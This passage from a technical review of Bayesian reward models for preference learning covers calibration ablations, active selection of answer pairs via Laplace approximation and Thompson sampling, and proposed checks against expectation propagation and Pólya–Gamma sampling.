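An ablation suggests that the prior improved calibration more than the Beta distribution did. With 32 examples, the calibration error was 0.26 for a point-estimate model that was also given the examples and 0.25 for the Beta model without a penalty for departing from its prior. Adding a penalty that weakened as the number of examples grew reduced the error to 0.10.

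The paper also proves that its training objective has a unique optimum for each pair. With a uniform prior and a penalty of weight λ/N for N examples, the optimal concentration is 2 + N/λ. For λ = 0.1, that is 12 with one example and 642 with 64, whichever answers are compared. Noise in people's choices changes only the mean, so the optimal concentration stays the same. At the optimum, the confidence therefore can't be used to identify unfamiliar answers, although a trained network may not reach the optimum exactly.

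In reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, multiplying each utility by the answer's confidence gave 53.8% accuracy on the MATH500 test, compared with 51.4% for a Bradley–Terry reward model. But with a larger λ, the Bayesian model gave only 50.2%.

### Choosing which answers to compare

Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, use a last-layer Laplace approximation to choose which answers to compare. A language model generates several answers to a prompt, and the program picks the first of the pair by Thompson sampling. The second is either another strong answer or the one whose probability of being preferred to the first is most uncertain. A parameter α controls the balance between these two rules.

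They tested this with Pythia-70M, using another reward model in place of a person. After 1,400 comparisons, the learned reward model predicted 59.7% of preferences correctly at the best setting, against 56.1% when the program compared two randomly generated answers. In a single run of 3,500 comparisons, the figures were 63.5% and 54.9%. The best setting in that run was α = 1, which uses a posterior draw to choose the first answer but ignores the uncertainty when choosing the second.

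The evidence is encouraging but limited. The smaller experiment had three runs and 500 test prompts, and the best α was chosen by comparing five values on the same test. The posterior covers about 512 weights in the head. Training also changed about 6 million weights in the last two layers, but the Laplace approximation treats the embeddings as fixed, so it misses the uncertainty about those layers.

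Cercola and colleagues also compared their neural network with a Gaussian process on a test function. When the function had ten inputs, the Gaussian process ran out of memory after 650 comparisons, while the network completed all 4,000. But the covariance matrix for 1,300 distinct options takes only about 14 megabytes, so the software, not the size of that matrix, probably caused the failure.

### No exact posterior to check against

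Research on Gaussian process classification used long MCMC runs to check which approximations were accurate. These studies of reward models have no such reference for the whole network. They evaluate methods by prediction accuracy, calibration, or a gold model's scores, all of which also depend on the backbone and the training data. A method can do well on these measures without closely approximating the posterior.

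None of these studies uses expectation propagation (EP), and *RewardUQ* does not list it in its survey of methods. The head alone is small enough for EP. With 512 weights and 1,400 comparisons, five passes would take about 2 billion operations, or a few seconds on a laptop. Pólya–Gamma sampling could supply the exact answer for comparison. Drawing 3,100 samples would take about 1.6 trillion operations, or less than half an hour at a billion operations a second.

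Such a test would be worthwhile because the error bounds on the Laplace approximation guarantee nothing for this head. The ratio n/√m is about 14, which is far too large, although the effective dimension may be smaller. In directions that the comparisons did not cover, the posterior is close to the Gaussian prior and Laplace should be accurate. Laplace is more likely to be inaccurate for a feature that almost always favours the chosen answer, such as length or a polite opening, because the posterior for the feature's weight is skewed, like the posterior for an option that has won every comparison.
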